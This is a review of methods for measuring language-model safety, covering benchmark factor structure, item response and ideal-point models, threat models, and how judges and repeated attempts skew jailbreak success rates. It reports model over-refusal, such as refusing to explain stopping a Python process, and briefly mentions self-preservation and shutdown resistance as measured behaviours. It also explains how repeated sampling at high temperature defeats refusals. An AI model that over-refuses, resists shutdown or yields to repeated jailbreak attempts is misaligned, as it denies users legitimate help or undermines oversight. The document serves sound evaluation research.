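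Some benchmarks mixed safety and reasoning. WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that test for over-refusal. Responses to the harmful prompts mostly reflected the safety dimension, while responses to the harmless ones were more closely related to reasoning. XSTest, which is split evenly between harmful and harmless prompts, correlated similarly with both dimensions (0.53 with safety and 0.46 with reasoning, in absolute value).

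A plausible reason is that recognizing a harmless request takes understanding. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama-2 refused, saying it could not help harm a living being. A model can make this mistake because it is cautious, misunderstands the question, or both.

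The analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no reasoning benchmarks, so it could not separate these causes. Their truthfulness factor may also partly reflect capability. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) cites earlier work in which TruthfulQA scores correlated strongly with general capability. Adding reasoning benchmarks to the same analysis would test whether the factor does too. Ai2 has already found that scores on BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes that people usually count as a safety test, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety.

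BenchMIRT also gives some support to a single scale for harmful requests. Six benchmarks of jailbreaks and harmful content, including HarmBench and StrongReject, all had correlations between 0.84 and 0.91 in absolute value with the same safety dimension. BenchMIRT's profiles correctly predicted 79% of held-out responses, against 70% for a method that used only a model's average score on the benchmark, but the average was slightly better for ranking models on held-out items.

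Ai2 warns that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. All of its models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the balance between caution and understanding may have changed in newer ones.

### How firm the factors are

Some of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 192 models are related, including 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal behaviour varied less within model families than between them, even across generations and sizes, so related models provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If the 134 models in the factor analysis came in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 between members of a family, they would provide about as much information as 24 independent models. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.58 between AdvBench and Health-ORSC would then widen from roughly 0.46–0.68 to 0.23–0.80.

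Small samples can also produce apparent trade-offs that disappear when more models are added. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 across seven models between results on AgentHarm, which gives models harmful tasks to carry out with tools, and part of R-Judge, which asks them to spot risks in records of what AI agents did. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. In simulations for *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026), Jiang, Kwon and colleagues found that the fitting methods that can handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item values when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

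The contextual-harm factor may partly reflect the scoring method. This is an inference from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' table of benchmarks and judges, not a finding they report. The two benchmarks that define the factor, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only ones scored by string matching. The table lists AdvBench as a test of harm refusal, so one would expect it to group with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench instead. A model that refuses in stock phrases would tend to do better on both string-matched benchmarks than one that declines in its own words. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks that shared design features, such as score format, sometimes correlated more strongly than benchmarks of the same concept.

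Al Hasan and Biswas also found evidence against a general trade-off between the two kinds of refusal. Across 21 open-weight models, the correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests was only −0.03, where a trade-off would produce a clearly negative one. They conclude that safety has two dimensions. But one unusual model, Airavata, has a large effect on this result. It refused 40.7% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Across 19 of the 21 models, the correlation on OR-Bench is −0.02 with Airavata and −0.41 without it.

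Their measure of harmful compliance also depended heavily on the judge. When two language models judged the same responses, the over-refusal rates they produced correlated at 0.99, but the harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. The judges disagreed most often about responses that gave partial help or began with a disclaimer. Measurements this noisy could make a real trade-off between the two rates look weak. The evidence supports reporting both rates, but it doesn't settle how closely they are connected across models in general.

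### One factor or several

Zhang and colleagues found one dominant factor on MultiJail, which contains only harmful requests. Separating strictness from good judgement requires harmless requests as well. The MultiJail factor may therefore measure the same thing as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' strictness factor.

More than one dimension can appear even among harmful requests, so this can't be the whole explanation. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the HarmBench responses of 81 models and compared a single scale with separate scales for direct requests, requests with a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. On held-out responses, the separate scales gave the actual response an average probability of 77.3%, compared with 72.5% for the best single scale.

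Much of this advantage came from the copyright items. Reproducing song lyrics depends on both whether a model has memorized them and whether it refuses. When Stewart and colleagues removed these items, separate scales for direct and contextual requests still predicted better in all five random splits of the data, but the average probability rose only from 74.6% to 75.7%. In the analysis with all three types, models' positions on the direct and contextual scales correlated at 0.785.

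Two traits that closely related can easily be mistaken for one. In the earlier example of ten tests in two related groups, a correlation of 0.785 between the traits would raise the eigenvalue ratio from 3.9 to 5.5, further above Zhang and colleagues' threshold of 3. A single scale can therefore summarize well how models respond to harmful requests and yet miss real differences between types of request. It may be enough to separate a weak model from a strong one, but not to show that two strong models are equally safe on contextual requests.

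Findings on behaviour beyond refusal are harder to reconcile. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, manipulation and resistance to shutdown. They found a general factor, with self-preservation as the main exception. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of only 0.107 between different alignment evaluations. This is more than chance would produce, but if every pair among ten evaluations had that correlation, the first principal component would capture only about 20% of the variance.

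The difference may be partly due to the scoring. Petrova and Burden used Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge throughout, with a five-point scale on which the top mark went to responses that were both appropriate and helpful. Applying the same standard to every scenario may reveal a real general trait that narrower tests miss. It may also make one appear to exist, if the judge tends to give higher scores to a certain style of answer. On a sample of 50 scenarios, the judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human score, so they weren't arbitrary, but the judge and the human raters mostly identified different faults.

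### A design that could settle the question

Desai and colleagues draw on a design that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959. Researchers using it measure every trait with every method, so they can tell whether two scores agree because they reflect the same trait or because they come from the same method. Existing benchmarks rarely allow this, since each usually has its own items and judge.

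A study of safety scales could give the same models direct harmful requests, contextual harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and questions that test truthfulness. It would collect repeated responses to each item and have several judges score every response to which their rules apply. Reasoning tests would help separate caution from misunderstanding. With 134 models, 200 items of each type and ten responses per item, the study would need about 1.07 million responses, fewer than the 1.9 million that Zhang and colleagues collected for MultiJail.

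The choice of models matters as much as their number. Researchers would need models from many unrelated families, and should test each solution on whole families left out of the fitting. Otherwise a solution with more factors could look better only because it was fitted to close relatives of the held-out model. If a single scale predicted the left-out families' responses as well as separate scales did under every judge, the case for a profile would be much weaker. If harmless requests still needed their own scale under every judge, one number could not replace the profile.

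Part of this could be done without collecting new responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their data, so others could have a language model rescore the AdvBench and Health-ORSC responses. If AdvBench then grouped with HarmBench and its link with Health-ORSC weakened, the contextual-harm factor would be mostly a product of string matching. If AdvBench and Health-ORSC still grouped together, the case for a third scale would be stronger.

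## The case that some safety traits have a right amount

The item response models described so far assume that a higher latent position always gives a better chance of passing an item. This is reasonable for arithmetic, where greater ability never makes a sum harder, but less so for caution. A language model with too little caution may explain how to make a poison, and one with too much may refuse to say which mushrooms are poisonous. For example, language models that ranked higher on the refusal strictness factor did better on HarmBench but worse on OR-Bench-Hard.

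*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities, where more is always better, from propensities. A propensity is a systematic tendency, such as risk aversion or sycophancy, and a model can fail by having too much or too little of it. The paper proposes giving each test item an acceptable interval. A model is likely to pass the item if its level of the propensity is within the interval, and likely to fail if its level is above or below it.

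### Ideal points

The idea comes from attitude measurement. Someone who wants a speed limit of 80 km/h and someone who wants 130 will both reject the statement "The limit should be 100". Lei and Rodriguez (2026), in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models*, call this disagreeing "from below" or "from above". Statistical models that allow for it are called ideal-point or unfolding models. David Andrich applied one to attitudes in 1988, and James Roberts, John Donoghue and James Laughlin published what is probably the best-known version in 2000.

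A simple ideal-point curve, given in *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (2021), has the shape of a bell:

P = exp(−½(kθ + d)²)

The chance of a positive response is 100% at θ = −d/k and falls on both sides. With k = 1 and d = 0, it is 61% one unit away from the peak and 14% two units away.

Fitting a rising curve to responses like these can misplace people on the scale. *pumBayes* (2025), which introduces software for unfolding models, warns that this can make extreme legislators look like centrists. For example, if a far-left member votes with the right against a moderate bill, a model with rising curves counts that vote as evidence that the member is moderate.

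### A curve with two sides

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues build their curve by multiplying a rising logistic curve by a falling one. If *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of an item's interval, the chance of passing is

P = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

Here *r* is half the width of the interval, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 is an adjusted discrimination that makes the curve steeper for narrow intervals. The division makes the chance exactly 100% in the middle of the interval, and the two adjustments together keep it close to 50% at each limit.

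Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and how to get the most gas out of them. A good response names the dangerous combinations but doesn't explain how to get the most gas. Let θ stand for caution, and let the item have an interval from −1 to 3 and a discrimination of 1. Then *r* is 2 and a′ is about 1.65. The last column of the table shows the two-parameter model with a difficulty of −1 and the same discrimination.

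| Caution θ | Chance of passing, interval −1 to 3 | Chance of passing, no upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 17% | 27% |
| −1 | 54% | 50% |
| 0 | 90% | 73% |
| 1 | 100% | 88% |
| 3 | 54% | 98% |
| 4 | 17% | 99% |

The two-parameter model is the special case in which too much of the trait never hurts. As the upper limit *u* goes to infinity, the falling curve and the divisor both approach 1, and a′ approaches *a*. The formula then becomes σ(a(θ − l)), which is the two-parameter formula with *l* as the difficulty. For a language model at θ = 0, raising the upper limit from 3 to 9 lowers the chance of passing from 90% to 78%, and raising it to 99 lowers the chance to within half a percentage point of the two-parameter value of 73.1%.

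Two different positions can now produce the same score. A language model that passes 54 of 100 items like this one could be at −1 or 3, and adding more items with the same interval would not show which. Adding items with a different interval would. If the interval ran from −3 to 1, a model at −1 would pass nearly every time and a model at 3 only about 4% of the time.

### Measuring four traits

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the method on four traits: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on things one doesn't know about. They wrote a rubric for each trait with levels from −3 to +3, and made 1,412 easy multiple-choice items so that failures would reflect the trait rather than a lack of ability.

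GPT-4.1 set the interval for each item. It started at level 0 and worked outwards, judging at each level whether an agent with that much bias would still choose the unbiased option more than half the time. One item offers a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515. GPT-4.1 gave this item an interval from −1 to +3, because only an agent with a strong taste for risk would gamble.

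This procedure makes level 0 acceptable on every item, so the right amount of each trait is no bias. Expected value is a reasonable standard for being unbiased about gambles, but caution has no such standard, so whoever wrote the rubric would have to decide how much caution counts as neutral.

The researchers then used system prompts, which are standing instructions, to ask 12 language models for seven levels of each trait. The measured levels usually followed the requested ones, with a correlation of at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and trait. For extraversion, only four of the 12 models reached 0.9.

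Positions measured without such instructions were less informative, especially for risk aversion. For 11 of the 12 models, pseudo-R² was 0.12 or lower. Pseudo-R² measures fit, and a value of zero usually means that the fitted curve predicts no better than the model's average pass rate. GPT-4o's position of −1.34 had a standard error of only 0.02, but its pseudo-R² was slightly negative, so a small standard error doesn't guarantee that the position explains the model's choices.

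### Predicting held-out tasks

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly. One version used 18 ratings of the abilities the question required, and another added the question's interval for ultracrepidarianism. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text provided, adding the interval raised the average AUC by 0.016 to 0.019, depending on how the system prompt had set the trait. Without the interval, the average AUC was between 0.67 and 0.69.

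They repeated the test on six existing benchmarks, including law school admission questions, this time adding the intervals for three traits. When the classifier predicted results on a benchmark it had not seen, the intervals raised the AUC by 0.019 on average and improved it for 10 of the 12 language models. When it had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the average gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

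These gains are modest, and they don't show that a model's measured position applies to new tasks. The classifiers used the questions' intervals, not the models' estimated values of θ, although according to the abstract, propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on others. A direct test would measure θ on one set of items and use it in the formula to predict responses to another.

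The results support using an interval instead of a single ideal point. Replacing each interval with its midpoint lowered the AUC on the 360 questions by 0.009 to 0.017. A midpoint of 0 could mean that any amount of the trait is acceptable or that only exact neutrality is.

### A battery of 28 traits

In October 2026, a team with some of the same members extended the method to 28 propensities, including cooperativeness, conformity, need for power and Machiavellianism. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the rubrics and 8,376 items. Neither this battery nor the original four traits include a tendency to refuse harmful requests, so it is still unclear how well the two-sided curve fits refusal.

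GPT-4o wrote each item to separate two neighbouring levels of a trait, and GPT-5.1 then judged each item's interval without seeing the intended one. The two intervals matched exactly for 30.5% of items, and both judged limits were within one level of the intended ones for 83.2%. The second figure is less impressive because a rater that always answered "−2 to +2" would score 67%. The battery uses six intended intervals equally often, and that answer is within one level of four of them.

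Errors in the intervals matter more here than errors in difficulty do on a rising scale. If GPT-5.1 sets every upper limit one level too high, the order of the models along the trait may not change, but the point at which the trait becomes excessive does. Romero and colleagues present the comparison only as a consistency check and haven't yet used the battery to estimate any model's position.

Each item in the battery also tests for either too little of a trait or too much, but not both. One item's intended interval might run from −2 to +3, the top of the scale, so that only a model with too little of the trait should fail. Another's might run from −3 to +2, so that only a model with too much should fail. Identifying the right amount requires combining both kinds of item.

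### A model at opposite extremes

Safety benchmarks have the same structure, because a model can fail by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses a reference panel of nine models to fit a separate Rasch scale to each kind of request. It then places other models on these scales, including Falcon-H1R-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

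| Scale | Range of the reference panel | Falcon-H1R-7B | After adding items suited to Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | −0.76 to +1.05 | +3.60 | +3.28 |
| Over-refusal | −1.27 to +0.81 | −2.20 | −2.22 |

The negative number means a high rate of over-refusal, not a low one. Wang and colleagues don't state the direction, but it follows from their method. They make the over-refusal items harder by making harmless requests look more suspicious, so passing must mean giving an appropriate answer, and a higher position means fewer wrongful refusals. The judge can also mark a response to these items as unsafe, so some failures may not be refusals, but refusal is the likelier explanation for a model as strict as Falcon.

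On both scales, zero is the panel average. Under the Rasch model, if an average panel model would refuse a harmful request half the time, Falcon, at +3.60, would refuse it 97% of the time. If an average panel model would answer a harmless request appropriately half the time, Falcon would do so only 10% of the time. Judged on the first scale alone, Falcon is far safer than every model in the panel, but someone who thinks there is a right amount of caution would say Falcon has too much.

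### Two rising scales instead

The Falcon result doesn't require a scale with an optimum, because Wang and colleagues described it with two ordinary scales on which higher is better. The same can be done with the two-sided formula. Give each language model one position, θ₁, for refusing harmful requests and another, θ₂, for answering harmless ones:

P = σ(a(θ₁ − b₁)) × σ(a(θ₂ − b₂))

If θ₂ always equals −θ₁, this becomes the product of a rising and a falling curve in the same variable, as in the two-sided model before its adjustments. A single scale with an optimum is therefore a special case of two rising scales, in which any gain in refusing harmful requests comes with an equal loss in answering harmless ones.

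Wang and colleagues' other results are evidence against such a strict trade-off. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct scored higher than granite-4.1-8b on both scales, with +1.02 versus +0.30 on refusing harmful requests and +0.46 versus −0.54 on over-refusal. The standard errors are around 0.03, so these gaps are too large to be sampling noise. If both results depended only on caution, Olmo would have to be more cautious than granite to explain the first gap and less cautious to explain the second. A simpler explanation is that Olmo is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. This ability raises a model's position on both scales, but a single caution scale can't represent it.

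The single scale needs only one number per model, and it may be good enough for traits where the two kinds of failure trade off. Researchers could use the battery to find out which traits these are, since half of its items detect too little of a trait and half detect too much. They could fit one position per model, then two, and compare how well each version predicts held-out responses.

A response to a request like the one about cleaning products can be unsafe or needlessly unhelpful, so a pass or a fail is not enough. A judge that records which error occurred, if any, as Wang and colleagues' over-refusal judge does, gives the information needed to place a model on both scales.

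### What "safer" would mean

When a safety trait has an optimum, a higher position on its scale isn't always safer. A model that becomes more cautious may first get safer and then less safe, and the turning point depends on the requests it receives. Suppose a general chatbot mostly gets requests with an interval from −1 to 3, while a homework helper for young children gets requests with an interval from 1 to 5. With a discrimination of 1, a model at 0 would pass 90% of the chatbot's items and 17% of the homework helper's. A model at 3 would pass 54% of the chatbot's items and 100% of the homework helper's. The model at 0 is therefore the better choice for the chatbot and the model at 3 is better for the homework helper, although each model's position is the same for both products.

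If higher is better on both scales, Olmo is safer than granite because it scores higher on both, but neither Falcon nor Olmo is safer overall because each scores higher on one. If "safer" referred only to the first scale and the second measured usefulness, Falcon would be the safest of the 14 models in the study, but a refusal to say which medicines are dangerous together would count as merely unhelpful, even when the person asking is about to take them.

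## The case that a comparison needs a stated threat

A general chatbot and a children's homework helper need different amounts of caution because they receive different requests. Attackers differ too. Someone who asks once how to write a computer virus and gives up after a refusal poses a different threat from someone whose program sends the request 400 times. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates often can't show which of two systems is safer, because the rates measure different things or measure the same thing badly. They don't object to searching for weaknesses without measuring anything, since one successful attack proves that a weakness exists.

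### The parts of a threat

In their account, a threat model has three parts. The success criterion specifies which responses to a request count as undesirable. The goal distribution specifies which harmful requests matter and how common each is. The conditions cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, such as whether the attacker can get past the classifiers around a model. A counting rule then turns the results of individual attempts into a success or failure for each goal.

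With one attempt per goal, these parts define the estimand

α = P(s(R, G) = 1)

where G is a random goal from the goal distribution, R is the model's response, and s is the success criterion, which gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Nobody can observe α directly. A tester picks a finite set of requests to stand in for the goal distribution and a judge to stand in for the success criterion, and the attack success rate that results is an estimate of α. If 24 of 200 requests succeed, the estimate is 12%. The estimand is the rate over all the goals that matter, as a perfect judge would score them.

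Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together justify a comparison. Conceptual coherence requires that it makes sense to compare the two estimands. A medical study that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, no matter how many patients it had. Measurement validity requires that each rate measure its estimand accurately. Testing more prompts reduces random error but can't fix a comparison that fails either condition.

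Attack success rates can rest on different definitions of success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges. JailbreakRadar can count an incomplete or fictional answer as a success if it makes useful progress towards the harmful request. JailMeter also checks whether the answer is complete enough. A model that tends to give vague, incomplete answers could therefore get a worse score from JailbreakRadar than from JailMeter, even if both judges applied their criteria correctly.

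The requests can also represent the goals poorly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues wrote as harmful requests for a 2024 comparison of jailbreaks. One prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which doesn't appear to break any provider's usage policy. Of the ten prompts about political activities, one asked for something that would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Yet Chu and colleagues had cited success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence that attacks worked despite the policy. A model that sensibly answers such prompts gets a worse safety score than one that refuses them.

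Comparing kinds of harm raises a similar problem. If attacks succeed on 40% of fraud prompts and 20% of weapons prompts, the model may be weaker on fraud, or the fraud prompts may be harder to refuse. The two rates would be comparable if each set of prompts matched what real users ask, but most test sets don't come from real use.

### One attempt or many

Because an attack success rate is a share of goals, it rises with the number of attempts each goal gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

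1 − (1 − p)^K

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared two jailbreaking methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. They reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one. But their method collected 392 responses to each request and kept the one that a scoring program rated most harmful, while the older method got a single final response. If each response independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The same method could therefore score 98% or 1%, depending on whether it gets 392 responses or one.

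The counting rule can also determine which model is rated safer. Suppose model A always fails on 10% of harmful goals and never fails on the rest, while model B fails 2% of the time on every goal.

| Attempts per goal | Attack success rate, model A | Attack success rate, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 10% | 63.6% |

Model B is safer against an attacker with one attempt, but model A is safer against an attacker with 50. Both rankings are correct, and choosing between them requires stating how many attempts the attacker gets. A reader can't calculate the other rows from a published single-attempt average alone, because those rows also depend on how the failures are spread across goals.

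Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect when they varied temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the average success rate for one attempt stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. More prompts had moved from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which adds up over 49 attempts.

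They also tested the effect of repetition alone on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in Chu and colleagues' study. They sent each of the 160 prompts 50 times at a high temperature, without any jailbreak. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for a single attempt with the same prompts, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, and some of the 83% probably comes from prompts that were never harmful. Still, much of a sophisticated jailbreak's apparent effectiveness may come from the number of attempts made.

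Testing each prompt a few times can still miss unsafe responses. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) defines a hidden failure as a prompt with no unsafe response in the first five tries but at least one in the next 20. A prompt with a 2% chance of an unsafe response on each try would meet this definition about 30% of the time.

### Judge errors that differ between models

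Two rates can mislead even when the goals, the number of attempts and the judge are all the same. A judge can make two kinds of error. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly marks as successes. If a fraction α of attempts really succeed, the judge marks TPR·α of all attempts correctly as successes and another FPR·(1 − α) wrongly. The rate it reports will therefore be, on average,

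expected rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected measured rates are 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B. These figures imply the following error rates.

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 |
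| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 |

The judge misses more real successes on A and raises more false alarms on B. Reporting only its overall accuracy would hide this. Both error rates differ by 0.14 between the systems, so if A and B have the same true failure rate, their measured rates are expected to differ by 14 points, whatever that true rate is. If both really failed on 2% of requests, A would appear to fail on about 17% and B on about 31%.

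Judges differ in accuracy. Mu tested six judges on 330 responses that people had already labelled, none of which were outright refusals. The best judge matched the human labels on 95.2% of the responses, while JailbreakBench's judge matched them on 85.5%. More than a third of the responses that JailbreakBench's judge classified as successful jailbreaks were false alarms.

There is also evidence that one judge can be more accurate on some models than on others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four models, then balanced the sample so that half the responses were harmful. Guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time. On responses to direct requests, HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. These accuracies are low partly because people labelled only responses that another judge had already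 marked as harmful. That left out most ordinary refusals, which are easier to judge.

Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. The judges may have applied different criteria, made different errors, or both.

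A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models used as judges. In the example, the correction gives 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5 for both systems.

The error rates have to come from human labels, and it would be cheaper to collect the labels once and reuse them for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing them assumes the judge's error rates are the same for every model. When they aren't, the correction can make the comparison worse. Applying the average of the two sets of error rates to both systems would give 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B, which widens the gap from 14 points to 23.

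Labelling each model's responses separately avoids this but takes a lot of work. With 200 human-labelled safe responses and a false positive rate of 5%, the standard error of that rate is about 1.5 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the failure rate of a model that fails 2% of the time.

### Three ways to score the same attacks

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested how much these choices matter. They ran eight jailbreaking methods against three small open models, with 50 harmful requests each, and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the response contains no phrase from a list of refusals. A trained classifier gives each response a risk score. In rubric scoring, the language model Qwen3-30B rates whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

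For one family of attacks, the success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with rubric scoring. That family ranked first of the eight under the first two procedures and last under the third. Many of the responses didn't refuse but didn't help either. Of 50 that the researchers reviewed from one model, 31 only restated the request. No procedure was always the strictest, since another method had a success rate of 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with rubric scoring.

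The number and arrangement of attempts also affected the scores. One method's score rose from 32% in the original set-up to 66%, and another's fell from 64% to 16%, after Nguyen and colleagues changed how many responses each could collect and how one of them searched.

The order of the models was more stable. Nguyen and colleagues state that their experiments do not show a reversal in the overall order. The table gives each model's average over the eight methods, calculated from the rates they published.

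| Model | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 44.8% | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 17.8% | 23.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 86.8% | 27.5% | 47.3% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them change. The gap between Llama 2 and Qwen3-8B is 29 points with keyword matching, 13 with rubric scoring and 3 with the classifier. Someone might call these two models equally safe based on the classifier's scores, but not based on keyword matching.

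The order also changed for some individual methods. Against one, Llama 2 was the least safe model according to the classifier, at 60%, and the safest according to rubric scoring, at 8%. Fifty requests and three models are too few to show how often this happens, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance.

In a separate experiment, they sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 100 times each, at a common default temperature. With one response per request, the success rate had been zero under all three procedures. With 100 responses, it was 100% with keyword matching, 80% with the classifier and 50% with rubric scoring. In an informal manual review, it was about 42%.

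Part of the difference may come from false alarms, which add up over repeated attempts just as real successes do. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently each time, would report success on 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts even if the model never failed. False alarms may also mean that the true rate is well below the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues report for repetition alone. Both studies used a classifier from Yangsibo Huang and colleagues' work, and the high temperature used to reach 83% tends to produce more incoherent text, which such a classifier can mistake for a harmful answer. The manual review still suggests that repetition has a large effect.

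### A scale that outlasts one threat

A comparison often has no winner once its scope is stated exactly. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, applied similar requirements to leaderboards of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Under Huang's procedure, one system beats another only if the data cover the stated mix of tasks, the choice of judge doesn't change the result, and the gap is at least two points with a confidence interval that excludes zero. Among the top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, 39 of the 45 pairs had gaps that were too small or too uncertain.

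Even a clear result may not last, because attackers find new methods and nobody knows which goals they will have next year or how many attempts they will make. A latent scale is meant to support claims that still hold when the threat model changes. It does this by measuring a property of the language model that explains its responses to many sets of prompts, including new ones.

The statistician Georg Rasch, who developed the Rasch model, worked on a similar problem in 1951. The Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how the reading of 125 former pupils had developed during school. The pupils had read harder texts as they improved, so their error counts weren't directly comparable. *On Specific Objectivity* (Rasch, 1977) describes a class of statistical models in which the difficulty of the test cancels out when two people are compared.

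The same cancellation can work for language models. Suppose models A and B both receive an item and exactly one of them responds safely. Under the Rasch model, the odds that it was A are

P(A safe, B unsafe) / P(B safe, A unsafe) = e^(θ_A − b) / e^(θ_B − b) = e^(θ_A − θ_B)

The difficulty *b* disappears from the comparison. If A is one unit higher on the scale than B and only one of them responds safely to an item, that one will be A 73% of the time, whether the item is easy or hard. The strongest reason to want a scale is that the comparison doesn't depend on which items the tester chose.

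Safety data don't fit this ideal, because items differ in discrimination. In the two-parameter model, the odds become e^(a(θ_A − θ_B)). With a gap of one unit, A would be the safe one 62% of the time on items with a discrimination of 0.5 and 88% of the time on items with a discrimination of 2. If one trait governs every item, A is still safer, but the size of its advantage depends on the items.

Rasch also limited the claim. In a passage that appears in *Dichotomous Rasch Model derived from Specific Objectivity*, he describes comparisons as specifically objective only "within the frame of reference". For language models, that frame is a stated class of models and a stated class of items. A scale that holds for single direct requests may not hold when a program makes 100 attempts, or for items that work differently in some models.

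The scoring rule has to stay fixed too, because item response theory turns a judge's errors into distance on the scale. Suppose two models have the same position and respond safely to 98% of a set of equally difficult items. The judge catches every unsafe response, but it wrongly marks 1% of the first model's safe responses as unsafe and 5% of the second's. The measured safe rates would be 97.0% and 93.1%, and under the Rasch model the two would appear 0.88 units apart.

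A fixed scoring rule can be applied with different software. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where English and French need different procedures but the same definition. But repeating an identical test can give incomparable results if the developer has trained the newer model on the test's prompts.

Even a single benchmark needs a defined population of prompts. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The difference between two models may be significant on the first measure but not on the second, because the second includes uncertainty about which questions happened to be in the benchmark. Statistical models that estimate a latent capability can reduce this uncertainty, but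 they need more assumptions about the data.

A scale does have one clear advantage over a single attack success rate. Once researchers have calibrated enough items, they can estimate a model's failure rate for many different threats without testing it again, by averaging

1 − σ(a(θ − b))

over the items that each threat involves. But that average requires a goal distribution, which has to come from a threat model. In the earlier Rasch example, two models one unit apart had nearly equal safe rates on the easiest items and very different ones on harder items. With a margin of one point, the lower model would count as no worse than the other against an attacker who sends the easiest items, and as much worse against one who sends the harder ones.

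## How the choice of prompts changes the ranking

Whoever assembles a safety test also decides how much each kind of harm counts. If 30% of the prompts are about fraud, then fraud makes up 30% of the score. An overall safe rate is a weighted average of the safe rates in the separate categories:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here s₁ is the safe rate in the first category, w₁ is that category's share of the prompts, and the shares add up to 1.

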